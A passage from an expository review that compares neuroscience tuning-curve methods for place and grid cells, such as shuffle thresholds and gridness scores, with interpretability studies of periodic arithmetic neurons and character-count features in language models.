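The usual remedy is to compare each cell with shuffled versions of itself. The researcher slides the cell's spikes along the animal's position record by a random amount, say seven minutes, and moves any that run off the end back to the beginning. This circular shift preserves the number of spikes and nearly all the intervals between them, but breaks their connection to position. Repeating it many times gives a null distribution for that cell. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* describes 1,000 shifts per neuron, with the 95th percentile as the threshold, which about 50 of every 1,000 untuned cells will pass by chance. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* required a cell to be in the top 1% and also exceed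 two minimum firing rates.

Scattering the spikes individually would be a weaker test. Cells fire in bursts and animals move continuously, so even an untuned cell has clumps of spikes on its map. A circular shift keeps these clumps, but scattering removes them, which makes the null scores too low. Consistent with this, Sheintuch and colleagues counted more place cells when they permuted the activity at random than when they shifted it.

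A threshold shows whether a cell is tuned but doesn't correct its score. The obvious correction is to subtract the average shuffled score, but this removes too much. Shuffled spikes spread over more bins than those of a tuned cell, so their bias is larger. Sheintuch and colleagues assume instead that, for a given cell, the two biases keep the same ratio as the recording gets longer. They measure the real score S and the average shuffled score H for part of the recording (time 1) and for all of it (time 2), and estimate the true information as

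S₂ − H₂ · (S₁ − S₂)/(H₁ − H₂)

Suppose S falls from 1.6 to 1.4 bits between 10 and 20 minutes, while H falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The real bias is shrinking half as fast as the shuffled one, so the estimate is 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 bits. Simple subtraction would give 1.0. In simulations where the true information was known, the scaled version reached 90% of it with under six minutes of data, while simple subtraction reached only 86% with the full 20 minutes.

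### Which cells count as place cells

Many laboratories use other rules, and the choice of rule greatly affects which cells are classified as place cells. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) applied four published methods to the same calcium recordings, made in eight sessions as four mice ran through a 200 cm virtual corridor.

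| Method | What a cell needs in order to pass | Cells that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Information about position in the top 5% of its own shuffles | 47.0% |
| Peak | A highest point on its map in the top 1% of its own shuffles | 34.5% |
| Stability | Closer agreement between its maps from the two halves of the session than between maps of randomly chosen cells | 16.5% |
| Combination | A field of suitable size and strength, with activity there on at least 20% of laps, and few shuffles that also qualify | 3.9% |

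Only 1.1% of the cells passed all four. The Information and Peak methods agreed best, with 28.7% of cells passing both.

Grijseels and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to specific features of the rules. The Stability method rejected cells whose field moved, appeared or disappeared partway through the session. Comparing odd laps with even laps would have kept many of them. In simulations, the Combination method missed fields narrower than 40 cm or wider than 160 cm, and many cells with more than two fields. The Combination method's original shuffle cuts the recording into chunks and reorders them. Replacing it with the Peak method's time shift raised the share of cells that passed from 3.9% to 14.8%.

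They conclude that laboratories using different methods study largely independent populations of cells, but the data don't quite support this for every pair of methods. The Peak and Stability methods shared 11.1% of cells, about twice the 5.7% expected from their pass rates if the two methods were unrelated. With only eight sessions, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). They recommend the Peak method because it did best on simulated cells, but those cells had Gaussian fields, and nobody knows which of the real cells are place cells. A cell whose activity rises steadily along the corridor, for example, has no field but still carries a good deal of information about position.

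*Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches to detecting place cells. Rodent researchers mostly use spatial information, often with a fixed cut-off of 0.25 or 0.5 bits per spike. Researchers who record from people with epilepsy mostly use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in firing across positions by the variation across laps at the same position. When Zhang and colleagues silenced a simulated cell's place field on up to 90% of laps, the ANOVA score dropped steeply but the spatial information hardly changed, because it is computed from the average firing map and does not account for variation between laps.

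With shuffle-based thresholds, the two measures mostly agreed. In rats, 69.4% of neurons passed both and 18.7% passed only one. In humans, 12.1% passed both and 5.4% passed only one. With a fixed cut-off of 0.25 bits instead of the shuffle, the measures agreed much less in the human data, where 1% of neurons passed both and 22.2% passed only one. Whether a neuron passes a fixed cut-off also depends on how its map was made, since smaller bins raise spatial information and smoothing lowers it. A shuffle-based threshold shifts with these choices because the shuffled data are binned and smoothed in the same way as the real data.

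Place cells may not be a separate class of cells. In *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells*, Talpir, Sheintuch and colleagues (2025) report that published estimates of their share range from 20% to 90% of recorded hippocampal cells. They simulated populations with different shares of place cells and looked for the share that best matched recordings from mice. The best match was 100% in familiar environments and lower in new ones. However, many of the cells that a standard test rejected in new environments did respond to position and had unstable fields.

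### Grid cells

For grid cells, theorists do have a standard functional form. It is the sum of three cosine waves whose directions are 60° apart, rescaled so that the rate never falls below zero:

λ(**x**) = (2A/9) · [3/2 + Σ cos(**k**_j · (**x** − **c**))], with j = 1, 2, 3

Here **x** is the animal's position, **c** is the centre of one field, and A is the peak rate. Each cosine is a set of parallel stripes. The rate is A where the crests of all three cross and the sum is 3, and it falls to zero at the lowest points, where the sum is −3/2. The vectors **k**_j all have length 4π/(√3 a), where a is the distance between neighbouring fields, so fields 50 cm apart come from stripes 43 cm apart. The five parameters are the spacing, the orientation, the two coordinates of **c** and the peak rate. Because the pattern repeats exactly in two directions, the joint activity of many grid cells with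 the same spacing forms a torus.

To decide whether a cell is a grid cell, researchers usually measure the symmetry of its rate map instead of fitting this equation. They first compute the map's spatial autocorrelogram by shifting a copy of the map, correlating the overlapping bins with the original, and plotting the correlation for every possible shift. For a grid cell, the plot has a peak in the centre, where the shift is zero, and a ring of six peaks around it, because shifting the grid by one spacing in any of six directions lines its fields up again. The plot does not depend on the grid's position on the floor.

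The researcher then cuts out the ring, leaves out the central peak, and correlates the ring with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after turns of 60° and 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. One common definition of the gridness score is

gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a 60° turn, and so on. Suppose r₆₀ and r₁₂₀ are 0.7, r₃₀ and r₁₅₀ are −0.4, and r₉₀ is −0.6. The score is then 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1. If the height around the ring followed a perfect six-peaked cosine, the score would be 2, the maximum. A four-peaked cosine, as from a square grid, would score −1.5, because it matches itself at 90°. Researchers set the threshold with circular shifts, as for place cells. Such shifts remove all spatial tuning, though, so a cell with a few irregular fields that happen to lie in a roughly triangular arrangement may also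 pass.

The gridness score can miss grids that are regular but distorted. Stretching a grid along one axis turns its ring of peaks into an ellipse, which adds a two-peaked component to the height around a circular ring. If the height at angle φ around the ring is cos 6φ + b cos 2φ, the gridness is (2 − b²)/(1 + b²). It falls from 2 for an undistorted grid (b = 0) to 0.5 when b is 1, although the firing still repeats perfectly. This matters in practice because grids deform in asymmetric and unfamiliar enclosures, as *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* notes. In a hairpin maze, where the path doubles back through parallel corridors, the grid cells' map repeats from one arm to the next, according to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026). A single gridness score for the whole floor would barely reflect that repetition.

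Box size also limits what the score can detect. On an 18-metre track, researchers found grid spacings from about 25 cm to about 3 metres, depending on where in the entorhinal cortex they recorded. In a one-metre box, a cell with a 3-metre spacing would show at most one field and look like a place cell.

A high grid score doesn't capture everything about a cell's firing. The autocorrelogram combines all the fields, so a change in one field's peak firing rate barely affects it, and the equation gives every field the same peak rate. Yet *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites an experiment in which place cells changed their firing patterns after grid fields changed in rate without moving. Some grid cells also fire only when the head points in a certain direction. A map of position averages this out, but a model that combines position, speed and head direction can capture it.

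### Place cells with many fields

The model of a place field as a single Gaussian bump came from recordings in small enclosures. Harland, Contreras and colleagues (2021) recount that most place cells had a single field in the classic enclosures, which covered less than a square metre. Recordings in larger spaces can test whether place cells have a single field in general or only when the enclosure is small.

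Rich and colleagues (2014) recorded from rats on an unfamiliar 48-metre track. They extended the track in stages, and the rats ran the full available length three to five times before the next extension. Many cells formed several place fields, and many others formed few or none. The fields were randomly located along the track, but cells differed in how readily they formed them. A two-parameter model described the whole population well.

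In *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021) recorded 235 hippocampal neurons while five bats flew back and forth along a 200-metre tunnel. They classified 83% of the neurons as place cells, compared with the 30 to 40% typical of small environments. These cells averaged 4.9 fields in each flight direction, and only 12% had a single field overall. Fields were 0.6 to 32 metres long. Within one cell, the largest field was on average 4.4 times as long as the smallest, and up to about 20 times as long.

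Eliav and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the pattern. Flight speed was nearly constant along the tunnel and did not differ between a cell's large and small fields. Neither recording quality nor the exact criteria for detecting a field explained the result. The pattern was present on the first day in the tunnel and also in bats raised in the laboratory. In a 6-metre environment, place cells had the familiar single fields.

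Chance may account for much of the difference between the two environments. At 4.9 fields per 200 metres, a 6-metre stretch contains 0.15 fields on average. If fields fell independently at that density, only about 7% of cells with a field in the 6 metres would have a second one there. The density may well be higher in small rooms, but the calculation shows how a cell with many fields can appear to have only one when recorded on a short track.

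Fitting a single Gaussian to a cell with several firing fields gives misleading parameters. Depending on the starting values, the fitted curve may cover only the tallest field, with the others absorbed into the background, or it may spread across several fields and be centred where the cell is silent.

Extra fields sometimes indicate that the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. When a corridor links two boxes that look almost the same, many place cells fire at matching spots in each, and in a row of four parallel compartments the fields repeat from one to the next. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* reports that fields repeat only when the compartments face the same way, unless the animal's head-direction system is damaged, which makes them repeat in any arrangement. Position within the compartment and the direction the compartment faces may describe these cells' responses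 better than position in the building, and a tuning curve over those variables could have a single bump.

The bats' irregular fields have no such repetition to explain them. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, propose a random model:

rate at x = max(0, g(x) − T)

Here g is a Gaussian process, a smooth random function whose values at any set of positions follow a joint normal distribution. Each cell gets its own random g. Wherever g rises above the threshold T, the cell has a field. When the threshold is high, two numbers determine the statistics of the fields: T divided by the standard deviation of g, and a correlation length, which describes how quickly g varies along the track. On a line, field lengths s then follow a Rayleigh distribution,

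P(s) = 2βs · exp(−βs²)

where β depends on those two numbers. The gaps between fields follow an exponential distribution. On a two-dimensional floor, the areas of the fields are exponentially distributed too.

Mainali and colleagues set the two numbers by matching only the average field length and the average gap in the bat data. The model then reproduced the full distributions of both. It described the field lengths better than the log-normal distribution that Eliav and colleagues had used, and it had one fewer free parameter. With the same two numbers, it also predicted features of the fields' shapes that were not used in the fit, including how many separate peaks a field contains and how peak rate increases with field size. The model agreed similarly well with data from rats on the 48-metre track, rats in an 18.6-square-metre arena and bats in a three-dimensional room, but less closely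 with data from mice on a 40-metre virtual track.

Mainali and colleagues suggest that place fields arise because each place cell adds up many spatially tuned inputs with mostly random connection strengths, which would produce a random g. If so, the underlying function is irregular, and recordings in a small box usually show only a single bell-shaped field. The model describes the statistics of a population and can't predict where a particular cell's fields will be, so a researcher still needs the rate map of a bat's cell to predict how it will fire 130 metres down the tunnel.

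## Can periodic functions describe the neurons that do arithmetic?

The standard equation for a grid cell is a sum of cosines. Researchers have also fitted sums of cosines to language model neurons, mainly those involved in arithmetic. The way people write numbers is a reason to expect periodic tuning in these neurons. The last digit repeats every 10 numbers, so a neuron that depends on it has a tuning curve with a period of 10. If a neuron depends on whether a number is odd or even, its tuning curve has a period of 2.

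### A small network that adds by rotation

The approach began with a network trained only to add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

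From the weights and activations they worked out its method. The network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle at the angle wa. It does this for five frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. For 100 + 50, all five cosines equal 1 at c = 37. At any other answer they partly cancel.

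Nanda and colleagues also fitted each neuron with a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, which has at most 13 independent coefficients. The fits explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). When they replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the fitted values, the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of each fit that depend on a + b, the loss fell by 77%. Neither change matters in practice because the loss was tiny to begin with, but the network's performance evidently did not depend on the parts of the tuning that the fits left out.

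Other papers report similar results for similar networks. *Assign and Add* (2026) shows a neuron whose pre-activations over all pairs of numbers almost perfectly match the wave that theory predicts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a stricter test that either keeps only the five strongest frequencies in the MLP activations or removes only those five. The test confirmed that models trained on modular addition and subtraction depend on these frequencies.

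Modular addition is itself periodic, though, so it is unsurprising that a network trained only on that task learned periodic functions. A language model learns ordinary addition, which is not periodic, as a by-product of predicting text.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied ordinary addition in three general-purpose models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which has ungated neurons and answered 80.5% of the problems correctly.

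They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and took a Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer. The transform splits the variation across numbers into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10.

Such peaks are weak evidence on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on identical text and compared the vectors each stores for numbers. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance. On the transformer's vectors, the classifier scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The peak reflects only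 how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are, not how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages. In the LSTM, the scatter was so large that the classifier could not tell the digits apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore needed to show that GPT-J uses the waves. They first wrote down a function for the whole residual stream at the token for a:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

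B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix of coefficients that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted by linear regression. Only eight of the nine entries contribute, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number. The points h(a) lie on what they call a generalised helix. An ordinary helix goes round a circle with a single period while climbing steadily, and the generalised one has four periods. The short periods keep neighbouring numbers apart. On the circle with period 100, 37 and 38 are only 3.6° apart, but they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

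The test was activation patching. For example, while GPT-J processed 81 + 25, the researchers replaced the residual stream at 81 with the helix's value for 37. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 62, the answer to 37 + 25. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before choosing one. They repeated this for five other tasks and four other kinds of patch. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer.

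| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The circle is the helix without its linear term, and the polynomial uses powers of a up to the ninth. The PCA (principal component analysis) patch keeps only the part of the real activation that lies along the nine directions in which activations vary most, so it assumes no functional form.

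For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. The circle did nearly as well as the helix, so most of the effect comes from the periodic terms. But the helix did worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which only requires the model to repeat a. So GPT-J must use some information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

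Overfitting is a concern because the 10,000 problems provide only 100 different activations at a, all from one prompt template. A left-to-right model processes a before it reaches b, so the activation at a is the same whatever b is. To check for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, and it still did better than PCA. They also shuffled the numbers before fitting, and the resulting helix had no useful effect on the answers. This suggests that the nine functions are not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement of numbers.

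### Fitting single neurons

If the residual stream at the last token contains helices for a, b and a + b, every neuron's pre-activation there should be a weighted sum of the same waves and straight lines. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted

N(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

where t takes the values a, b and a + b, and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each t has one slope, four wave heights and four shifts, which makes 27 parameters per neuron. Four of them are redundant. The slope for a + b duplicates the other two slopes, and with whole numbers, changing the shift of a wave with period 2 only changes its height. The remaining 23 are few compared with 10,000 prompts. Fitted to pure noise, they would explain about 0.2% of the variance.

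GPT-J has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect on the answer from gradients and kept the top 4,587, about 1%. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when they fixed all the other neurons at their average values. Because they chose neurons by their effect on the answer, the sample did not favour neurons that looked periodic.

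They then patched the fitted pre-activations into the model in place of the real ones, which gave roughly 75% of the original performance. If that ratio holds for all 4,587 neurons, the model would complete about 60% of the prompts instead of 80%. The paper describes the fits as "roughly as effective" as the real pre-activations, which overstates their effectiveness, though the fits were best for the neurons with the largest effects.

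This test is more informative than a high R² would have been. In the same paper, a straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but even a small error in position on the line is enough to change an answer from 62 to 63. Adding two numbers by adding their positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

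However, Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the neuron fits only with the real pre-activations. Unlike for the residual stream, they didn't try a polynomial or any other alternative, so a different function with 27 parameters might also have recovered 75%. They also ran the checks with held-out and shuffled numbers only on the helix in the residual stream.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the periodic account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Shifting an answer by 10 doesn't change the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the slower parts of the helix can distinguish the correct answer from one that is off by 10.

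Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. The helix for a + b accounted for less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's. They suspect that Llama's gated neurons allow it to add by a modified method.

### Simple rules instead of waves

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They argue that these models have no single method for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron applies a simple rule and slightly raises the logits of the answers that satisfy it.

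One Llama-3-8B neuron is highly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to a remainder, such as when the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits. Many of these rules combined can identify 158, though no single one does.

For each of the four arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers. They listed the prompts on which each neuron was most active and compared the list with the prompts that fit each rule. They counted a neuron as applying a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, and the rest had no clear pattern.

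Two ablations tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses on matching prompts. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a given prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply.

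Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features exist but call them "only a partial view". Many of their own rules are periodic too, though. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to Llama-3-8B neurons that matter for addition whether it is written in symbols, word problems or code. For the symbolic version, about 72% of the labels were for remainders or digit patterns, and 27% were for ranges. Remainders repeat by definition, and so do many digit patterns, such as a fixed last digit, which recurs every 10 numbers.

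### Telling a wave from a rule

For short periods, the two descriptions can both be true of the same neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation for a result n is

10 cos(2π(n − 3)/10) − 8.5

This smooth wave equals 1.5 when n ends in 3, −0.4 when n ends in 2 or 4, and lower values for every other last digit, so after the ReLU the neuron is active only for results that end in 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted pre-activations, would find a wave with period 10, while Nikankin and colleagues, who looked at activations, would find a rule about the last digit.

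Even without the ReLU, their classification could not distinguish a wave with period 10 from a neuron that responds only to numbers with one particular last digit. In both cases, the top tenth of responses come from numbers that share a last digit. The responses to neighbouring digits would separate them. On a cosine with period 10, the numbers next to the peak reach 81% of its height, whereas the other neuron would not respond to them.

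The accounts do conflict over broad humps. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 50 must peak again at 150, whereas a neuron that applies a range rule peaks only once. Kantamneni and Tegmark's data can test this for the sum, which goes up to 198, but not for a or b, which stop at 99, after a single cycle. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000. If their subtraction neuron is really silent for results of 50 to 80 and 250 to 280, no wave with a period of 100 can describe it. (The choice between single humps and steadily rising curves for number neurons belongs to a later section.)

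A direct comparison would fit periodic functions and rules to the same neurons with similar numbers of parameters, then replace the neurons' activations with each fit's predictions on new problems. Neither team did this. Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons that follow a rule but never replaced their activations with the values the rule predicts.

The accounts also differ on how neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of separate rules. If a model adds by rotation, neurons with the same period should combine to produce the correct angle, even if no neuron does so alone.

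### One set of neurons for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons working together in this way in Llama-3.1-8B. The study tested the model on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times, and plain addition problems with numbers up to 100.

To locate the calculation, they looked for small parts of the residual stream that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add. Just after it, those swaps worked much less well, but swapping the answer worked. They concluded that this MLP does much of the adding.

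They then searched the layer for neurons whose output weights point mostly into the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Using a cut-off they chose by eye, they found 28, or 0.2% of the layer. Each neuron's average activation was periodic in the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. (Kantamneni and Tegmark's equation has no terms for 20 or 50.) The same search found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

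The next table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, when Feucht and colleagues changed the activations in layer 18. For the three calendar and clock tasks, the table covers questions that add at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

| Task | Unchanged | All other neurons in the layer set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 | 14 |
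| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |

Removing the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons did far less harm than removing these 28. Flipping their signs was worse than silencing them, as expected of waves, because flipping a cosine shifts it by half a period, so it favors wrong answers. But without the 28 neurons the model still got 24% of addition problems right, far above chance, so it must have other ways to reach some sums. Removing the rest of the layer hurt addition mostly when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods.

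The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector whose angle represents the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with period 10 also point to 2, the last digit of 22. We would have no reason to expect this if the neurons followed a collection of unrelated rules.

A single neuron can still appear to follow a rule. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds only when both inputs are even. Its average activation as a function of the sum has a period of 2, which hides that it does not respond to two odd inputs, even though their sum is also even.

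The gates may explain how Llama combines its two inputs. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on the hours task, one set of input weights mainly reads the starting time and the other mainly reads the number of hours to add. The neuron then multiplies the two. If α and β are the angles for the two inputs, multiplying their cosines gives

cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

The first term is the wave for the sum. A second neuron that multiplies the sines gives ½ cos(α − β) − ½ cos(α + β), and subtracting this from the first neuron's output leaves only cos(α + β). Nanda and colleagues found this identity in their small network. Llama can only approximate it, because the Swish function flattens negative inputs to the gate. On plain addition, both sets of weights in all 28 neurons responded to both numbers, so the explanation fits that task less well.

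Surprisingly, the neurons have the periods of decimal arithmetic. Llama appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and only later convert 14 to February. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, so Llama could in principle go six steps round from August instead, but the neurons would then have periods related to 12.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between tasks. When they moved the answer part of the residual stream from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across such prompts, it output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. Prompts with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. They would have produced the same number if the model had represented the answer on a circle of months.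 Patching from 6 + 8 into a months question tended to make the model answer February. The circle for the answer became detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. The patched sums were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5, and Feucht and colleagues adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, their results were most consistent when they counted Saturday as 0. They can't explain either numbering, but removing the 28 neurons clearly makes the weekday answers worse.

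*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the circuit a "truly general and reliable algorithm", which may be a fair description of the addition, but the model's final answers are much less reliable. With up to 24 months to add, Llama answered every months question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the count passed December. Patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of the months questions Llama got wrong, so many of the mistakes must arise when later layers convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the layers do this conversion.

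## Do language models have units tuned to position in a line of text?

A language model has to work out its position in a line of text, whereas in an arithmetic problem the prompt contains the number that a neuron responds to. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues such a text must predict where each line ends.

Suppose each line is limited to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52, so a newline should come first. A person can see this at a glance, but a language model receives token numbers, which carry no information about length. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the word it is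 about to write. A unit that helps with this could be tuned to the character count, the number of characters since the last newline.

### Neurons tuned to token position

Researchers first found position-tuned neurons with a simpler variable, the token's place in the whole text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models receive each token's position as part of their input, so their neurons don't need to count. The neurons use ReLU, and Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each one was active at each of 2,048 positions. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position:

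I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p ln(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) ln((1 − f_p)/(1 − f)) ]

Here f_p is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, f is the fraction over all positions, and T is the number of positions. The first term is the spatial information used for place cells, measured per time step instead of per spike. The second term adds the information from positions where the neuron is reliably inactive.

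They kept neurons that scored above 0.05. This is a low threshold. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second would just pass. But some neurons were tuned very sharply. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active in certain ranges of positions and silent in the others, whatever the text was about. Their patterns were similar apart from a shift, and together they covered every position.

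Neurons of this kind were the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models had none. Their positional neurons marked broader ranges, such as every position after a certain point. The sharp patterns also took a long time to learn. In a 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained, they were present after 300,000 batches of text but not after 150,000.

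Token position is of little use for breaking lines, because ten tokens can take up 20 characters or 60.

### Ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually put the newlines in the right places.

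They averaged the activation of each of a crosscoder's ten million learned features at each character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves and varied strongly with the count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curves overlap, so about two features are active at most counts, and the curves are wider at higher counts.

The tuning curves worked where other methods had not. The team had first tried probing and patching the model directly, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong variables, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Reading the passages that activated each feature hadn't helped much either, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines and their differences became clear only on the synthetic text.

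Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the whole residual stream after the second layer at each of the 150 counts, and found that six directions accounted for 95% of the variance of these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a single twisting curve, a feature manifold. The ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches.

The 95% figure doesn't include the scatter of individual tokens around the averages. A classifier the team trained to read the count from a single token's vector had a typical error of 5 characters. A linear regression on the same kind of vector had an R² of 0.985, but that still allows errors that matter, as with the straight line fitted to GPT-J's numbers. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² also implies a typical error of about 5 characters, which is enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

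Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace. In the first, the researchers ablated the subspace in an early layer. Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

The second experiment changed the model's internal representation of the count. It used the aluminum prompt, where the true count was 42. In three neighbouring early layers, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another. They did this at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens six characters apart so that they stayed consistent. Changing only the part of the vectors in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Both experiments tested the subspace as a whole, so they don't establish what any one of the ten features contributes.

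To decide when to break a line, Haiku must compare the count with the line width. It represents the width at the newline tokens, along a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison. A head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

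These heads also have tuning curves over the number of characters remaining in the line, and each head's curve peaks at a different number. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the combined output of three heads separates all the values in the relevant range.

Some strings can also disrupt the heads' tracking of where the line began. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a sensible place to start counting characters. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. The number of characters since the last newline is therefore the right variable for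 ordinary prose, but not for every text.

### Where the comparison with place cells stops

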